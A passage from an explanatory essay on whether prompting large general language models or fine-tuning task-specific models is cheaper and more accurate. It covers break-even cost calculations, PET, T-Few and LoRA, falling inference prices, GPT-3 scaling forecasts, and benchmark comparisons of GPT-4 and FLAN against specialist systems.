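The break-even number applies to each task separately. If a company makes a million calls for one task, a specialist is cheaper at the prices above, costing $10,100 against $12,200 for a general model. If the company spreads those calls over 50 tasks of 20,000 calls each, it needs 50 specialists, which cost $255,100 in total, while one general model with 50 prompts costs $22,000.

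For each of those small tasks, setting up a specialist model costs 25 cents per call, before running costs. The realistic alternative to the general model may be having staff do the job by hand or not doing it at all.

A business often doesn't know in advance how much use a tool will get. If it starts with a prompt and customers ignore the new feature, it loses $200 instead of the $5,000 a specialist model would have cost. One reader of nostalgebraist's posts expected developers to start with a few-shot prompt, release the product, collect data and fine-tune later. That order makes sense under the cost model because the company pays for a specialist only once it knows the volume justifies one, and by then it has real messages to label.

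### The practical case against prompting in 2020

OpenAI announced in June 2020 that it would sell access to GPT-3. In response, nostalgebraist wrote a second post asking whether few-shot prompting was ready for real applications. Brown and colleagues had studied the technique as a scientific question, so their paper didn't cover speed, reliability or how to combine several prompts in one product.

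According to the post, prompting lets anyone who can write English try an idea immediately and revise it. It also lets a developer treat each prompt as a small function and chain several together without training a model for each. For example, one prompt could find the complaint in a message and another could judge its tone.

Each of those functions runs the whole large model, so the product may be slow. A product can succeed or fail depending on whether a call takes a tenth of a second or ten seconds, and GPT-3's response times weren't yet well understood. When calls are chained, both delays and mistakes add up. If each of five steps is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the whole chain is right only 59% of the time.

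Later measurements give an idea of how much size slows a model. *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) timed 16 open models on several tasks. A model with 0.5 billion weights took 5 milliseconds to judge whether a film review was favourable and handled 193 reviews a second per processor. A model with 72 billion weights took 57 milliseconds and handled 2 a second per processor. The small model was also slightly more accurate on the reviews, at 92% against 89%, but it got only 38% of school maths problems right, against 81% for the large one. All 16 were general models, so the results don't show what fine-tuning adds. They do suggest that prompting a small general model is a third option for easy tasks.

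nostalgebraist was more concerned about data. GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens was too small to convey a subtle style or a specialised subject. nostalgebraist had fine-tuned GPT-2 to imitate a blog using about 3.65 million tokens of its text, nearly 1,800 times as much as would fit in a GPT-3 prompt. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was one of the first exciting uses of GPT-3, turned out to run on a fine-tuned version.

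The limit on prompt length also kept a prompted GPT-3 from improving with use, because a full prompt has no room for new corrections. When staff correct misfiled messages, the shop can add the corrections to a task-specific model's training data and lower its error rate over time.

Later models accept much longer prompts, but examples cost money on every call. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) estimates that adding k solved examples multiplies the computation needed for a prediction by about k + 1. If the shop's $0.002 buys a zero-shot call, 40 examples of similar length would raise the price to about $0.08. The generalist's errors cost the shop $0.01 per call on average, so the examples would cost more than they saved even if they eliminated every mistake.

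A provider can reduce this cost by processing the examples once and storing the results, but the stored results take up memory. Storing them for a model built like GPT-3 would need over 144 gigabytes in an extreme case of 32 examples with 512 tokens each.

### Are 1,000 labels enough?

nostalgebraist's alternative was to sit down and write the labels. If a task might be profitable, the post argued, it's worth paying an expert for a day or two to label about 1,000 examples, which is enough for a modern pre-trained model such as BERT. nostalgebraist had built a specialised system this way and was still benefiting from it a year later.

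Labeling 1,000 examples in two eight-hour days leaves just under a minute for each, which is plenty for a short customer message but far too little for a long contract. At an assumed $50 an hour, the labels cost $800. If the shop could keep the specialist's total set-up cost to $1,000, the break-even point would fall from 696,000 calls to about 116,000. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on whether 1,000 labels are enough.

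Some SuperGLUE results support the claim. Two of its tasks, COPA and WSC (identifying what a pronoun refers to), have well under 1,000 training examples each. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) lists scores showing that a fine-tuned T5 beat few-shot GPT-3 narrowly on COPA and by 93.8% to 80.1% on WSC. But T5 had also trained on many other labelled tasks, so it wasn't learning from those few hundred examples alone.

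Other results are evidence against this claim. BERT-Large had a lower average score than few-shot GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, even with about 125,000 labels. BERT's failures on HANS also showed that more labels don't always cover the right cases. The claim looks reasonable for classifying short texts with a strong pre-trained model, but none of this evidence supports it for counting and arithmetic tasks like DROP.

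### Memory favours whoever pools the customers

In nostalgebraist's experience, memory was a bigger problem than training for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning BERT took about 15 minutes on an ordinary rented cloud GPU, but each fine-tuned copy of BERT-Large took up about 1.3 gigabytes, and a product that used many copies had to hold them all in memory at once. With GPT-3, an extra task needs only an extra piece of text.

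But GPT-3 itself, at two bytes per weight, needs

175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 gigabytes,

which is as much as some 270 fine-tuned BERT-Large models. Even that comparison is generous to GPT-3, because the 1.3-gigabyte figure assumes four bytes per weight. At two bytes, roughly 500 BERT-Large models would fit in the same space.

A shop with ten tasks would need 13 gigabytes for its specialist models, far less than its own copy of GPT-3 would take. But a provider serving 10,000 such shops would need 130,000 gigabytes to hold a separate BERT model for each of the 100,000 tasks, whereas the shops could share one GPT-3, or as many copies as their traffic required. Sharing also keeps expensive hardware busy, while a specialist that gets one message a minute occupies memory all day and is mostly idle.

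Pooling makes the generalist's low set-up cost possible. The provider pays for the 350 gigabytes and recovers the money through the price per call, so a customer can start with only a prompt.

Developers could fine-tune a single model on all their tasks at once, and they already did this with BERT. But there were several competing ways to do it, each with its own problems, and prompting let developers avoid choosing among them.

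### Specialists became cheaper too

The cost model assumes that task-specific models are expensive to set up. Researchers soon found ways to train them with very few labeled examples, which is the best evidence against prompting as a way to save money.

Schick and Schütze did it with *pattern-exploiting training*, or PET, just a few months after GPT-3 came out. Someone first rewrites the task as a sentence with a blank and picks a word for each label. For the shop, the sentence could be the customer's message followed by "This is about ___", with words such as "delivery" and "billing" as the options. The model already knows how to fill in blanks from its pre-training. If s(y | x) is its score for the word that stands for label y in message x, the probability of that label is

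q(y | x) = exp s(y | x) / Σ exp s(y′ | x)

where the sum runs over all the labels y′. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the correct word on the labelled examples. PET does this with several wordings and trains more than one model on each. Together these models label a large batch of unlabelled text, and a final classifier trains on the result. A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over several rounds with growing batches.

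Schick and Schütze trained a model with 223 million weights on 32 labelled examples per SuperGLUE task and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. Their training method, PET, averaged 74.0 on the benchmark, and its iterative version, iPET, averaged 75.4. GPT-3, which was 785 times larger, averaged 71.8. Training took several hours on one GPU. A business usually has plenty of unlabelled text, and the researchers got similar results without using any.

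With only 32 labels, these specialists still scored about 14 points below T5, which had reached 89.3 with the full training sets. On WiC, the word-meaning task, PET scored 50.7% and iPET 49.3%, no better than chance or few-shot GPT-3. Some tasks apparently need more than 32 examples, whichever method is used.

Liu and colleagues went further with a recipe called T-Few. They started with T0, a version of T5 with 11 billion weights that other researchers had fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as prompts. T-Few leaves all of those weights alone. It adds short lists of new numbers that scale some of the network's internal signals up or down:

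new signal = l ⊙ x

Here x is a list of signals inside the network, l is the list of learned multipliers for the task, and ⊙ means multiplying them item by item. With every multiplier set to 1, the model behaves exactly as before. The researchers compared T-Few with few-shot GPT-3 on tasks that T0 hadn't trained on, using a median of 41 labelled examples:

| | T-Few | Few-shot GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
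| Accuracy | 72.4% | 66.6% |
| Operations per prediction | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Training operations per task | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | None |
| Storage per task | 4.2 megabytes | 16 kilobytes |

T-Few was more accurate than GPT-3 and used over 1,000 times less computation per prediction. GPT-3 has about 16 times as many weights, uses about twice as many operations per weight because of its different design, and reads about 40 times as much text because its prompt includes examples. Storing the processed examples would remove most of that last factor, but GPT-3 would still need about 32 times as much computation. Training T-Few on a new task took half an hour on one GPU, cost about $2, and used as much computation as 20 GPT-3 predictions.

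T-Few scored 75.8% on RAFT, a set of 11 tasks meant to resemble real work, with 50 labelled examples each. The human baseline was 73.5%, and GPT-3 scored 62.7%.

At these prices, labels and staff time make up nearly all of the specialist's set-up cost. If the shop could build one for $500 in total, the break-even point in the example would drop to about 43,000 calls. But much of T-Few's success came from general training that someone else had already paid for. T0 scored 66.9% with no examples, about the same as few-shot GPT-3, so the task-specific training added only 5.5 points. All the tests also involved choosing among given answers, so they didn't cover jobs such as summarising or drafting a reply.

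Another method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), undermined the memory argument. Microsoft researchers introduced it in 2021. A neural network stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction made from two thin matrices:

W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is small. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 holds about 151 million weights. With r = 4, the correction needs only 98,304 weights, stored in B and A.

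According to Liu and colleagues, the best methods of this kind could match ordinary fine-tuning while changing as little as 0.01% of a model's weights. For GPT-3, that would be 17.5 million numbers, or 35 megabytes per task, compared with 350 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy. A provider can therefore keep one general model in memory and store a small add-on for each customer's task. Corrections to the weights make it awkward to process requests for different tasks together, but T-Few's multipliers avoid this problem.

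Cheap add-ons turn a specialist from a separate model into a small file that only works with a general model, so the general model is still necessary.

### What falling prices change

Calls to general models have become much cheaper since 2020, but estimates of how fast the price has fallen range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because they hold different things constant.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, published the widest range of estimates for how fast prices fell in 2025. For several scores on each of six tests, it found the cheapest model that could match the score over time and fitted a trend line to the prices. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

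Each figure in that range describes a different test, score and period, so the range isn't a margin of error around one rate. The lowest price for matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or roughly tenfold a year. The lowest price for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from $7.50 to $0.12 between May and December 2024. Annualizing that 62-fold drop gives an enormous rate, but it assumes the decline continues beyond the seven months the data covered. The fastest trends all began after January 2024.

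Those estimates also left out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Customers pay for these steps:

cost per call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a model charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. If the message and instructions total 500 tokens and the answer is five tokens, the call costs about $0.0005. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the call costs about ten times as much at the same token prices.

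Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the earlier estimate less than ideal evidence for this reason, and puts the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, took 43 million output tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from that December. The newer model charged more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

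In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by token prices at the time. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold each year. The rate varied greatly with the level of performance, and on GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A business with an easy sorting task may therefore save much less than the headline rates suggest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

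The newest estimate of price at fixed performance comes from Roodman (2026), who found in *The plunging price of thought* that prices have fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of OpenAI's o3, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question in January 2025. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, a figure that Tabarrok (2026) also cites in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The price in this example fell more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

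Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the capability-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). Zhu measured prices across the whole range of models on sale, while Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score. New models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, and Zhu found that the price of the same model, followed from month to month, fell only about 7% a year. Zhu had too little data to establish any decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task.

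Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also reports fairly slow price declines, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Even so, Du finds that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026.

Roodman's rate is more relevant to the shop, which needs a fixed standard of work and can buy from the cheapest provider that meets it. But the shop gets that rate only if it keeps switching models, and it has to retest its prompt each time.

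List prices may not match what customers pay. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the effective price businesses paid for tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, based on data from the spending-management company Ramp. GPU rents rose over the year, according to Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. A company that runs its own specialist model on a rented GPU pays those rents directly, so its cost per call can rise while the cost of calling a general model falls.

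At Roodman's rate, a tenfold price cut takes about 11 months. That raises the shop's break-even point only from 696,000 calls to 941,000. The shop gains more if it keeps paying $0.002 a call and uses the lower prices to buy a better model. The break-even point rises to 1.09 million calls if the better model's error rate is 15% instead of 20%, and to 2.53 million if it matches the specialist's 10%.

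## Did the gap close as language models grew?

By 2023 GPT-4, a general model working from a prompt, had overtaken the best rival systems OpenAI listed on several tests where GPT-3 had trailed. It still trailed on DROP, the test of counting and arithmetic where GPT-3 had been furthest behind. Larger general models scored higher, but their data and training had also changed and specialist models had improved, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

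### GPT-3 in eight sizes

The cleanest early evidence about size comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, each on 300 billion tokens of the same mix of text. Brown and colleagues averaged each model's scores on 42 tests that measure accuracy. The average rose steadily with size when the prompt contained only an instruction, and faster when it also contained solved examples.

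These are few-shot scores for four of the sizes, next to the best published results of 2020:

| Test | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 33.5 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Winogrande | 51.3 | 59.1 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 25.5 | 36.7 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| Natural Questions | 1.7 | 9.7 | 21.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
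| WebQuestions | 5.5 | 19.6 | 33.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 68.0 |

Every size of the general model is compared with the same record score, so any gain by the model narrows the gap. Growing from 13 billion weights to 175 billion took about 13 times as much computation. It cut the gap from 14.3 points to 6.3 on HellaSwag and from 12.0 to 4.0 on WebQuestions, but only from 33.7 to 27.0 on the ARC science questions.

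Larger models also benefited more from solved examples. On Natural Questions, examples added 1 point to the smallest model's score and 15 to the largest's. On LAMBADA, where the model supplies a missing last word, the examples lowered the smallest model's score by 21 points and raised the largest's by 10. But on HellaSwag, the zero-shot and few-shot scores differed by at most about half a point at every size.

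Brown and colleagues warned against treating the 42-test average as a rigorous measure. Ten of the tests were arithmetic, where the largest model suddenly did much better than the smaller ones, and this made improvement in the average appear to speed up at the largest size.

### Where size helped late or hardly at all

On WiC, the word-meaning task, even the largest model scored no better than guessing. On ANLI, a set of inference questions written to fool language models, only the largest model scored above chance, in the third round. That round has only 1,500 development questions, but Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation of a score at 1.2 points, so the rise of about 7 points is too large to be luck. The smaller models' scores gave no sign that a larger model would do better.

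Scores rose less on PIQA, the test of everyday physical common sense. Going from 1.3 to 13 billion weights added 5.6 points, compared with 25.4 on TriviaQA. The smallest model already scored 64.3% on PIQA, well above the 50% that guessing would earn, so there was less room to improve.

Arithmetic improved most abruptly. The model with 13 billion weights solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The largest model got 100% of two-digit additions, 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. It probably had not memorised the answers, because the researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and because the model made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one.

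Part of the jump may come from the scoring, which counts a sum as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right independently of the others, it solves about 10% of the sums at 46% accuracy per digit and about 80% at 93%. Doubling the accuracy per digit therefore raises the score about eightfold. Some readers also blamed GPT-3's tokens, which split numbers into irregular chunks that a model has to decode before it can add.

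### Two forecasts from the same curves

Two blog posts from 2020 extended GPT-3's curves to larger models and came to different conclusions.

*Predictions for GPT-N* (2020) plotted scores against model size and judged most of the trends by eye. About half of the tested skills seemed unlikely to gain much from larger models, including HellaSwag, LAMBADA, CoQA and the RACE exams. Others, such as TriviaQA and the ARC questions, seemed to be rising in a straight line. The post warned that eight measurements were a thin basis for any forecast, and it was wrong about HellaSwag, where GPT-4 later scored 95.3%. One reader had already pointed out that every curve has to flatten as it nears 100% accuracy, but a flattening curve can still pass a specialist model's score.

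Lukas Finnveden made the other forecast and returned to it in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022). It used the models' *prediction loss* in place of their size:

loss = −average of log P(next token)

Lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a loss of log 8, or about 2.08. Finnveden avoided plotting scores against model size because all eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which was more than the smaller ones needed by the rules of the time. The extra text made the smaller models unusually good for their size, so a line through the eight scores would have understated what a larger model with more data could do.

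Finnveden grouped the tests into 11 categories and rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the highest score that seemed possible. (The normalised score instead puts the specialist at 1.) Finnveden then fitted a straight line and an S-curve to each category's scores against the logarithm of the loss. An S-curve suits a score that starts at chance, rises, and levels off near a maximum.

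To find out what a given loss would cost, Finnveden used a *scaling law*, a formula that OpenAI had fitted to many training runs:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are measured constants. Adding weights helps less and less if the data stays the same, and the reverse is also true. Training takes about 6ND operations, the same estimate that gave GPT-3's training cost. The cheapest way to reach a loss L is then roughly

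N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2

D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71

Lowering the loss by 10% takes about 4 times as many weights and 2.8 times as much text, or 11 times as much computation.

The method assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of data while the other is large and trained on little. Most categories improved at similar rates, though the method doesn't assume that every skill does. Finnveden therefore thought a modest increase in scale was less likely to produce a sudden jump across many tasks.

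Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousand times as much computation, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought they would more likely than not arrive with 100,000 to a million times as much, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better hardware and software might lower that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. These forecasts were about answering nearly every question correctly in almost every category, a much higher bar than matching the specialist models of 2020.

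### Later models on the 2020 curves

The first good check of the trend came in 2022 with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. It was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. Finnveden found that its average score was almost exactly on the trend, but results varied by category. PaLM did better than expected on SuperGLUE and made large gains on ANLI. It was on trend for reading and common sense, and below trend for factual questions, text completion and Winograd-style pronoun tests.

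Finnveden put little emphasis on the average because the category weights were arbitrary. Google also hadn't published PaLM's loss on the same text, so PaLM's position on the horizontal axis was an estimate. After two years of improvements in training methods, PaLM should have scored above a trend fitted to GPT-3, so landing on the trend could count as slightly disappointing.

The scaling law was also out of date by then. DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla had shown that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. In its formula, the part of the loss that more training can remove is

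reducible loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training text, the first term is 0.06 and the second is 0.25. By this formula, doubling GPT-3's text would have lowered its loss over three times as much as doubling its size. So "scale" in these forecasts has to include the amount of training text as well as the number of weights. A developer who wanted to narrow the gap in 2020 would have done better to train a model of the same size on more text than to train a larger one.

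In 2023, Finnveden redrew the graphs with the Chinchilla formula, which predicts faster progress for the same computation, and added two models. One was PaLM 2, whose size was known only from a press leak. Google had reported its scores with one solved example instead of several. Compared with the older models' one-shot results, PaLM 2 was roughly on trend on average, like PaLM, with the same categories above and below the trend.

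Only four of the more than twenty tests had published scores for GPT-4. The model did better than the curves predicted on ARC, worse on WinoGrande and DROP, and about as expected on HellaSwag. Its average was again on trend, or slightly below it if better training methods should have given GPT-4 an advantage. This comparison relies on an outside estimate by Epoch AI that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 65 times as many as for GPT-3.

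Together, the updates suggest that results from smaller models were a fair guide to how much larger models would improve on average, but not to which tests they would improve on.

### Predicting GPT-4 in advance

OpenAI ran a stricter test, since it could make its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, describe fitting the losses of much smaller models, trained in the same way, to the curve

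L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the training computation and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. Models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation predicted its final loss on a private collection of code very accurately.

Low loss is not itself useful to anyone, so the researchers also tried to predict scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used models with at most a thousandth of the computation and fitted

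−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the fraction of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. On a logarithmic scale, an improvement from 1% to 2% is as large as one from 40% to 80%, so progress is visible long before a model can solve most problems. An exact-match score, like the one for GPT-3's arithmetic, does not show this progress.

The method only works if the small models occasionally succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the one group they published a graph for. The forecasts for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

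Larger models did worse on some tasks. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise from its odds, ignoring the outcome. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did well. A forecast based on the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Even a perfect forecast of a general model's performance can't predict the gap on its own, because the gap also depends on how well task-specific models perform by then.

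### GPT-4 against the best rival on each test

Achiam and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores on seven tests with the best results they knew of, including those of systems built or trained for the test. GPT-4 scored higher on six and lower on one. The differences are in points, and a negative number means GPT-4 scored lower.

| Test | Examples in GPT-4's prompt | GPT-4 | Best rival | Type of rival | Difference |
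|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 | 86.4 | 75.2 | Prompted general model | +11.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 25 | 96.3 | 86.5 | Fine-tuned model | +9.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10 | 95.3 | 85.6 | Fine-tuned model | +9.7 |
| GSM-8K | 5 | 92.0 | 87.3 | Fine-tuned model with extra ranking of answers | +4.7 |
| WinoGrande | 5 | 87.5 | 85.1 | Prompted general model | +2.4 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 67.0 | 65.8 | General model with a method for choosing among programs | +1.2 |
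| DROP | 3 | 80.9 | 88.4 | Specialised numerical-reasoning model | −7.5 |

MMLU is the general-knowledge test, and GSM-8K consists of school maths problems. DROP's scores are F1 and the others are percentages of correct answers.

Only three of GPT-4's six wins were over proper specialists, which it faced on four tests. On MMLU and WinoGrande, the best rival was another general model working from a prompt, and the HumanEval rival was built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. One of the three wins over specialists was on GSM-8K, but OpenAI had included part of that test's training set in GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 was not new to the task. Its clearest wins over specialists were therefore on HellaSwag and the ARC questions, both by nearly ten points.

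GPT-4's prompts also contained solved examples on every test except HumanEval, so the table gives very little evidence of how far a zero-shot GPT-4 would have been from the specialists, although most people would give it only an instruction.

On DROP, GPT-4 still scored below the task-specific model it was compared with, but the gap had narrowed. GPT-4's few-shot score was 92% of the task-specific model's, up from 41% for GPT-3.

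### A higher score is not always a smaller gap

The gap has two moving ends:

change in gap = specialist's gain − generalist's gain

Task-specific models gained 25 points on CoQA from 2018 to 2020, so a general model that improved by the same amount over that period would have remained just as far behind.

Four tests appear in both the GPT-3 and the GPT-4 papers, which makes it possible to do the sum:

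| Test | Gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Change in best listed rival | Gap in 2020 | Gap in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 44.4 | −0.7 | 52.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 44.8 | 8.0 | 27.0 | −9.8 |
| WinoGrande | 9.8 | 0.5 | 6.9 | −2.4 |
| HellaSwag | 16.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | −9.7 |

All four gaps shrank, and in three cases GPT-4 overtook the specialists. The specialists improved much less than GPT-4 did, and their 8-point gain on the ARC questions was far too small to keep up.

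The third column evidently omits some rival scores, however, so GPT-4's leads are upper limits on how far ahead it was. The best DROP score listed in the GPT-4 paper is 0.7 points lower than the one OpenAI had listed three years earlier, and GPT-4 was 8.2 points behind that older record. The listed HellaSwag record is 85.6%, the same as in 2020, perhaps because nobody had beaten it or because OpenAI had missed a higher score.

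The task-specific models had also benefited from scale. The maths specialist was a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a large general model, so building larger general models can improve both general and task-specific performance.

### What changed besides size

GPT-3's eight versions differed in size but were trained on the same text. No such comparison is possible between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training computation, and had adopted new training methods by then, including some that teach a model to follow instructions. Changes in size, data, computation and methods may all have raised the scores, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

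The format of the multiple-choice tests also changed. GPT-3 usually scored each option separately, while GPT-4 received all the options together and picked a letter. This lets a model compare the options, so the new format may explain some of the 44.8-point rise on the ARC questions. But GPT-4 had the disadvantage of fewer solved examples to work from, with 25 on the ARC questions and 5 on WinoGrande, compared with 50 on each for GPT-3.

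Contamination probably doesn't explain the large wins, but it could explain a small one. Achiam and colleagues found that about 25% of HumanEval overlapped with GPT-4's training data. Without those problems, GPT-4's score fell from 67.0% to 65.6%, just under the rival's 65.8%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was behind, because the rival's score still included all the problems, but GPT-4's original lead was too small to be strong evidence that it was better. About a fifth of the DROP questions they sampled also overlapped with the training data, but removing them didn't lower GPT-4's score. For HellaSwag, they used unpublished questions.

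Some of these tests were also nearly too easy to show differences between strong models. People score 95.6% on HellaSwag, and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. At that level, a better specialist model can score only slightly higher, and many of the remaining errors may come from bad questions. Two models can tie on such a test and still differ widely on harder tasks of the same kind. Finnveden made a similar complaint in 2022 and expected newer, harder tests such as MMLU to be more informative than ones that models had almost solved.

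### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

The fairest way to isolate the effect of size is to prompt and fine-tune every model in one family on the same task, then see whether the two scores converge as the models grow. GPT-3's eight sizes provide only the prompted scores. Recent studies provide fine-tuning scores for much smaller models.

*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on three sizes of GPT-2, which had to judge whether film reviews were favourable. Prompting got slightly better with size. Fine-tuning did better at every size, with gains of more than 30 points, and the gap stayed about the same. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so any prompted model that trailed by more than 30 points scored below 70%, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

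This is direct evidence that the gap can persist as the prompted score rises, but it comes from an easy task and an old family of models. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and no training in following instructions. GPT-3 still couldn't do ANLI at 13 billion weights, so a flat gap among models this small is weak evidence of what happens at 100 times the size.

Newer models of different sizes usually differ in design as well, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested several families of small models on relation extraction, the task of finding how the people or things in a text are connected, and drew trend lines only between sizes of the same family. The line for SmolLM was still doubtful, because the larger model belonged to a later generation than the smaller one and had trained on different data. The study therefore treated Qwen2.5,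 whose models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights came from one generation, as the better guide to the effect of size. Solved examples in the prompt helped the smaller models most, the opposite of what Brown and colleagues had seen with GPT-3.

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) comes closest to the right design with modern models. It trained language-model agents to ask useful questions that nobody had requested, and compared each one with the same model given only a prompt. It applied one training recipe to models of three sizes, with the same budget for the trained and prompted versions. Size had opposite effects on two sets of tasks, so the paper does not rank the sizes. A second kind of training, based on preferences between questions, produced no larger gain at 32 billion weights than at 8 billion.

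The same study shows that the answer can depend on the rules of the comparison. It tested three trained versions of a model from another family, IBM's Granite with 8 billion weights. With equal budgets, all three beat the prompted model on two sets of multi-step questions, by 0.04 to 0.06 on the study's coverage score. When each version could choose when to stop asking, all three did worse than the prompted model.

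## What besides size closed the gap?

Developers began to fine-tune pre-trained general models on labelled data from many tasks, including data used to train task-specific models. Later they also rewarded the models for reaching correct answers through long written reasoning. Both changes raised scores without making the models larger. General models then beat several systems built for finance, medicine or programming, but they were usually newer or used more computation, so those wins are weak evidence that generality itself helped.

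### Practising on many tasks

GPT-3 often did badly with an instruction alone because few web pages consist of an instruction followed by its answer. Instruction tuning supplies that kind of text. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, describe Google's version, FLAN, which started from a language model with 137 billion weights:

1. They collected 62 labelled datasets and sorted them into 12 groups by type of task, such as translation or judging sentiment.
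2. They wrote ten instructions for each dataset. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a verdict on one.
3. They set one group aside and fine-tuned the model on the others, using at most 30,000 examples from each dataset.
4. They tested the tuned model on the group they had set aside, with no solved examples in the prompt.

They repeated the last two steps for each group they tested, so FLAN is several models. They also removed tasks closely related to the one being tested. Before testing inference, for instance, they left out the paraphrase datasets. The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and used less than 2% as many training steps as pre-training.

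The best evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after tuning. FLAN's scores here are averages over several wordings of the instruction:

| Test | Untuned, zero-shot | Untuned, with 1 to 5 examples | FLAN, zero-shot | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 39.9 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 38.5 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film-review sentences (%) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
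| IMDB, sentiment of whole film reviews (%) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

(Wei and colleagues list the two translation records the other way round from the GPT-3 paper, which the table follows.)

The model that translated from Romanian was tuned without any translation data, yet its score almost quadrupled. The tuning brought out an ability already in the weights, as the one sample translation had done for GPT-3. On IMDB film reviews, FLAN came within 1.4 points of a fine-tuned BERT without having trained on any sentiment data.

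Tuning helped much less where the model lacked the underlying skill. Translation into Romanian stayed more than 20 points behind. On the inference dataset MNLI, FLAN averaged 51.1%, against 92.2% for a fine-tuned T5. Guessing gives 33.3%, so FLAN's normalised score was only 0.30. On DROP, which involves counting and arithmetic, FLAN scored 21.9 F1.

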